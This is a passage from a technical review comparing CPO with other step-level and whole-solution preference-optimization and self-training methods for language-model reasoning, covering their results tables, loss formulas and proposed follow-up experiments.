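For the question-answering tasks, Zhang and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. CPO beat CoT on F1 in all nine comparisons. With LLaMA2-7B on Bamboogle, ToT beat CPO by 1.6 points in accuracy but trailed it by 2.3 points in F1.

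On Bamboogle, ToT with LLaMA2-13B has an accuracy of 53.8% but an average F1 of only 43.0. An exact match has an F1 of 100, so accuracy couldn't be higher than average F1 if it counted only exact matches. "Accuracy" must be more lenient, and may count any answer that contains the correct one.

Both measures score only the final answer. In the "Annabel Lee" question, the untrained model first gave the date of Poe's enlistment, May 27, 1827, then the date of his death, and reported the death as its answer. The trained model gave the irrelevant death date first, then the enlistment date, and reported the enlistment. Perhaps both models repeated the last date they had written, in which case the trained model was right only because of the order.

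The path that ToT selected for this question had a different flaw. It dated the enlistment to August 16, 1827, which contradicts the other two chains. Its final answer was just "1827", though, and all three chains agree on that year. In training, CPO would have marked the August date as preferred.

Zhang and colleagues present this example and the one about Maine as signs of better reasoning. They did not measure how often the individual steps were true or relevant.

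## Copying the best path, comparing whole answers or comparing steps

CPO is one of several methods that train a model on reasoning sampled from the model itself. They differ in what the model learns from those samples.

The simplest view is that the model should copy what worked. TS-SFT does this by training the model to imitate the best path the search found. On this view, training improves by finding better paths, with a stronger search or a better evaluator.

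Pang and colleagues compare whole answers. In Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, the model writes 30 solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Correct solutions are treated as preferred and wrong ones as dispreferred. The method assumes that a developer can check an answer but not the steps that led to it.

Other methods compare steps, because one bad step can ruin a solution whose other steps are sound. CPO does this, as does MCTS-DPO, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) introduced shortly before CPO. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a path to a complete answer and uses the result to update the estimated value of every step on that path. MCTS-DPO then pairs the highest-valued and lowest-valued steps at each depth. Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) trains only on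 the first wrong step of a solution, paired with a correct step from the same point.

Online reinforcement learning trains on newly generated answers instead of stored pairs. The model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and each update makes better-than-expected answers more probable and the others less so. The updated model generates the next answers, so the training data reflect its current mistakes. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* that this approach drew researchers' attention away from Monte Carlo tree search, because the search took a lot of computation and was complicated to train with.

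### What rejected thoughts teach

Zhang and colleagues tested whether dispreferred thoughts help by adding them to the training data in increasing proportions. At 0%, the model learned only from preferred thoughts, through supervised fine-tuning (TS-SFT). At 100%, every preferred thought had dispreferred counterparts (CPO). The table shows LLaMA2's accuracy in per cent.

| Share of data with dispreferred thoughts | Bamboogle, 7B | Bamboogle, 13B | Fever, 7B | Fever, 13B |
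|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.4 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| 25% | 30.4 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 47.8 |
| 50% | 31.2 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| 75% | 32.0 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 49.2 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 52.0 | 53.2 | 49.2 |

Only the 7B model's gain on Fever is large, at 5.7 points, or about 17 of 300 claims. The other three gains range from 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the 13B model got slightly worse at 25% on both datasets.

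Besides changing the data, moving from 0% to 100% in this test replaces the supervised loss with the DPO loss and probably adds a lot of training. CPO makes about 204 updates per epoch. At the same batch size, TS-SFT would make about six if it trained on one selected path for each of 200 questions. TS-SFT's learning rate was twice as high, but that would not make up for the difference.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to choose the dispreferred thoughts: only the lowest-scoring sibling, every sibling that scored below the preferred thought, or all siblings regardless of score. With the same number of training samples, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the selected path is a better guide to quality than the intermediate scores, and they chose to use all siblings because that yields the most pairs.

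A less favourable reading is that if it hardly matters which thoughts the model learns to avoid, their content may not matter much either, and CPO may gain mainly by reinforcing the preferred thought many times. To test this, CPO could be compared with TS-SFT run for as many updates, and with a version of CPO that replaces each dispreferred thought with one from an unrelated question. If CPO still clearly beat both, the original dispreferred thoughts would have to be teaching the model something specific.

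Pang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that failures are useful, though for whole solutions. They added a likelihood term to the DPO loss, as in Contrastive Preference Optimization, but divided it by the length of the solution:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is that length in tokens, and they set $\alpha$ to 1. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K after one round:

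| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Plain DPO on the pairs | 61.8% |
| Copying the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| Copying, with twice as much data | 66.9% |
| DPO plus the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Training the model to copy the correct solutions also made the wrong ones more probable, by almost as much, which makes sense because a wrong solution to a word problem shares most of its vocabulary and layout with a correct one. Plain DPO widened the gap in probability between the two but made the correct solutions less probable than before. The combined loss made the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

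So training on wrong solutions helped, but only when the loss also kept the correct ones likely. CPO uses plain DPO, which has no separate likelihood term. Its preferred thoughts appear in many pairs, which may have some of the same effect, but adding the term would be easy to test and could improve the method.

### The shared opening of two paths

Zhang and colleagues argue that whole paths are the wrong unit for a tree search, because paths from the same tree often begin with the same words. Their comparison method, full-path preference optimization (FPO), applies DPO to the selected path and another complete path. Suppose that both start with the text $p$ and continue with $w$ and $l$. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so

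$$\begin{aligned}
\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)
&= \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x, p) \\
&\quad - \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(l \mid x, p) \\
&= \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(l \mid x, p).
\end{aligned}$$

The terms for $p$ cancel, and so do the matching terms for the reference model, so the gradient has no term that directly changes the probability of the shared opening. In the paper's example, the preferred path is "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 = 11", but the dispreferred path ends in 15. The first ten tokens are identical, so only the last one contributes to the gradient. On Bamboogle, the shared opening made up 28% of the total length.

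The algebra is correct, but it explains less than it seems to. If two paths differ only in their last thought, the FPO loss equals the CPO loss for that pair of thoughts. CPO adds pairs for the earlier states. FPO can also train early thoughts when the other path starts differently, and every later token then counts as well. It trains an opening thought directly unless all the complete paths in the comparison share it. On average, 72% of the text still contributes.

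Sibling thoughts can also share an opening. In the example about the easternmost state, the "Maine" and "Florida" thoughts both begin with the question of which state is easternmost, and those words cancel in CPO just as they would in FPO. Zhang and colleagues give the 28% figure for full paths but no equivalent for siblings. Sibling thoughts are much shorter than full paths, so shared openings could make up an even larger part of them.

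A later method, *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), deliberately trains on pairs of solutions that share an opening. It looks for the critical step in a solution, the one that most increases the chance of a correct answer, and estimates that chance by letting the model finish the solution four times from each step. The model then writes new continuations from the critical step, and DPO trains on a correct and an incorrect one. The two texts are identical up to and including that step, so that part cancels out of the loss. Yet this version beat ordinary DPO on all seven benchmarks tested. On MATH-500, for instance, it scored 86.8% against 82.4%. Cancellation can evidently be useful when it directs training towards the part of the solution that decides the outcome.

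Penalising correct steps may be as much of a problem for FPO. Suppose a losing path makes the same correct first step as the winning one, but in different words. Because the wording differs, the two versions don't cancel out, and training makes the losing path's version less probable along with the mistake that follows. Lai and colleagues used this argument to support Step-DPO. CPO reduces the problem, because it never penalises a whole path for a single late error, but it can still reject a sound thought whose sibling happened to be on the selected path.

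The measured difference between CPO and FPO is small in any case. Zhang and colleagues report that switching from CPO to FPO lowered accuracy on Bamboogle by 4.6% in relative terms, making FPO "even worse" than supervised fine-tuning (TS-SFT). CPO scored 32.0%, so that drop puts FPO at about 30.5%, compared with 30.4% for TS-SFT. On 125 test questions, FPO and TS-SFT are level, and CPO is about two questions ahead of both. One could test whether cancellation matters by training FPO only on paths that differ from the first word and comparing it with ordinary FPO trained on the same number of pairs.

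### One step, every step or the whole solution

Xie and colleagues compared steps with whole answers more directly. They started from a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and used a similar amount of computation for the step-level and whole-answer variants. ARC-C contains difficult school science questions, and CSQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
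|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Whole answers, new samples each round | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Steps, new samples each round | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Steps, all samples from the starting model | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |

Training on step comparisons and training on whole-answer comparisons score within about one point of each other on three of the four datasets. Step-level training is 11.7 points ahead on CSQA and slightly behind on MATH.

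*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than Contrastive Preference Optimization, reports a much worse result for whole solutions. Plain DPO lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2-7B from 88.3% to 27.3%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 78.5% to 62.3%. A third model's accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Step-DPO was safer but had little effect, changing accuracy by −0.8 to +1.9 points across four models and two test sets.

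Whole-solution DPO raised accuracy for Pang and colleagues and for Yu and colleagues, so it does not always lead to such a collapse. The starting model and training settings must matter a great deal, which makes a single comparison between steps and whole solutions weak evidence about which is better in general.

Full-Step-DPO trains on every step but gives the steps different weights. A reward model first assigns each step $i$ a score $r_i$. In the preferred solution, the step's weight in the gradient is

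$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

and in the dispreferred solution the sign of $\gamma$ is reversed, so that the worst steps count most. Suppose that three steps of a wrong solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, their weights are about 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. The bad step gets more of the blame, but the two good ones still get more than half of it between them.

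With $\gamma = 0$, all steps count equally, as in ordinary DPO. With a very large $\gamma$, only one step counts, much as in Step-DPO. An intermediate value did better than either extreme. Full-Step-DPO improved all four models on both test sets, by 1.0 to 3.7 points.

Yu and colleagues connect step comparisons to reinforcement learning in a theorem. The advantage $A(s, z)$ of a step $z$ is the amount by which it changes the expected reward from state $s$. If the preferences between steps follow the advantage, step-level DPO has the same optimum as maximising

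$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(z_i \mid s_{i-1})\; e^{A(s_{i-1}, z_i)/\beta}\right].$$

This is weighted copying. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points gets a weight of $e^2$, about 7.4, and a step that lowers it by 20 points gets a weight of about 0.14. Weighted copying leads to the same distribution as DPO when the advantage is the reward, because DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$.

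TS-SFT can be seen as a crude form of weighted copying that gives every thought on the selected path a weight of one and all other thoughts a weight of zero. It gives a step that decided the outcome the same weight as a step that any path would have contained. CPO could do better, but the theorem applies to it only to the extent that its preferences follow the advantage, and a thought's place on the selected path is a rough substitute for the advantage. The experiments in *GPO* don't test the theorem directly, because they pair complete continuations, not single steps.

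They do suggest that some steps deserve more training than others. With reinforcement learning, restarting from the critical step gave 87.9% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 79.9% from a random step. CPO branches at every step of the selected path and gives all pairs the same initial weight. Weighting the pairs by estimated advantage, while leaving the trees unchanged, would show how much CPO loses by starting with equal weights.

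### Who judges the steps

Advantage estimates require correct answers, which CPO does not use. MCTS-DPO uses them for only part of a state's value, which is the sum of the state's outcome (1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution) and the model's confidence that the reasoning so far is right. The search then passes the outcomes back to earlier steps, so a step that the model is confident in loses value if it keeps leading to wrong answers.

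Xie and colleagues also measured the model's own judgement using AUC, the chance that the model rates a correct case above an incorrect one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The evaluation prompt normally contained an example answer taken from the known solution.

| AUC of self-evaluation | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the example answer | 74.7% | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Without it | 62.0% | 48.1% | 55.8% |

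Self-evaluation without the answer was useless on MATH and weak on the science questions. This is a concern for CPO, because its evaluator never sees the answer. Including the reference solutions in the search also raised the accuracy of MCTS-DPO's training signals from 81.2% to 97.9% and the trained model's score on MATH from 32.2% to 34.7%.

CPO still improved on CoT in every comparison, so its labels must have carried some useful information. It was tested on different tasks, many of them easier to judge than competition mathematics. Pooling many judgements can also make up for a weak evaluator, but not for one with an AUC of 48.1%, which is no better than chance. CPO would probably fail on problems of that kind with that kind of model.

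When the correct answers are known, labelling steps can take little computation. To train the reward model for Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues labelled every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of a wrong solution 0. Many of these labels are wrong, but with 32 solutions per problem, the errors largely averaged out. Labelling each step by simulating how often it led to a correct answer took far more computation and changed accuracy by only about one point.

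Tu and colleagues found something similar when they selected whole solutions for DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, pairs chosen by final answer alone raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 63.0%. Pairs chosen by a reward model that scores steps gave 62.8%. A refined version that also used high-scoring wrong solutions as dispreferred texts gave 64.0%.

CPO's datasets all come with correct answers, so one could easily run the missing experiment by selecting the final path in the original trees once by self-evaluation and once by correctness, then training a model on each set of pairs. The difference in the two models' performance would measure how much is lost by doing without labels.

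### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

In its main experiments, CPO searches once and trains on the resulting pairs for several epochs. As the model changes, it may stop making the mistakes in these pairs, and the pairs include none of its new mistakes. Xie and colleagues prove that a version of this problem can occur. If the original model almost never produces a bad answer that the current model favours, a fixed data set will probably contain no pair that penalises that answer, and the model can still favour it after training. Sampling from the current model reveals such answers.

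Their results agree with this on ARC-C and CSQA, where fresh samples led by about six points, but on GSM8K and MATH the lead was below one point. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model, which had already trained on a large amount of mathematics. The comparison on ARC-C and CSQA is not quite fair, because the version with fixed samples used 19.2% of the training data and the version with fresh samples used 47.8%. Another drawback of fresh sampling was that accuracy on validation questions rose and fell in cycles.

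Pang and colleagues separated the effect of new samples from the effect of more data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%. Running a second round with pairs from the updated model instead raised it to 78.0%. The next two rounds added 3.1 and 0.5 points.

DPO can come close to online reinforcement learning if the pairs are fresh. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using 8,000 math questions, and chose the pairs by checking final answers. They gradually raised the sampling temperature to keep the solutions varied. The table gives average accuracy on five hard benchmarks.

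| Model | Training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zero | Online reinforcement learning | 48.8% |
| DPO-VP (Tu and colleagues) | Iterative DPO | 48.2% |
| PURE-VR | Online reinforcement learning | 47.7% |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO | 47.0% |

DPO-VP needed one 80 GB GPU, whereas SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 Nvidia H100s. The gain from DPO depends on the base model, though. A single round improved Qwen2.5-7B by up to 7.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B by only 1.1. Self-training works best when the model already produces a fair number of correct solutions.

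Even fixed pairs can be enough when the starting model is strong. Yu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and compared training it with DPO on pairs from the starting model against training it with PPO, a standard online reinforcement-learning algorithm. DPO scored higher on four of seven benchmarks, and PPO scored higher on the other three, including both sets of problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

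None of these studies used CPO's pairs. It is unclear whether CPO's repeated rounds stopped helping because of the self-evaluation, the loss of variety or chance. Running several rounds with checked answers and a rising temperature, and testing on a set much larger than Bamboogle, would distinguish between the first two explanations. An online reinforcement-learning run with the same model, questions and total computation would show whether the tree search is a better use of that computation.
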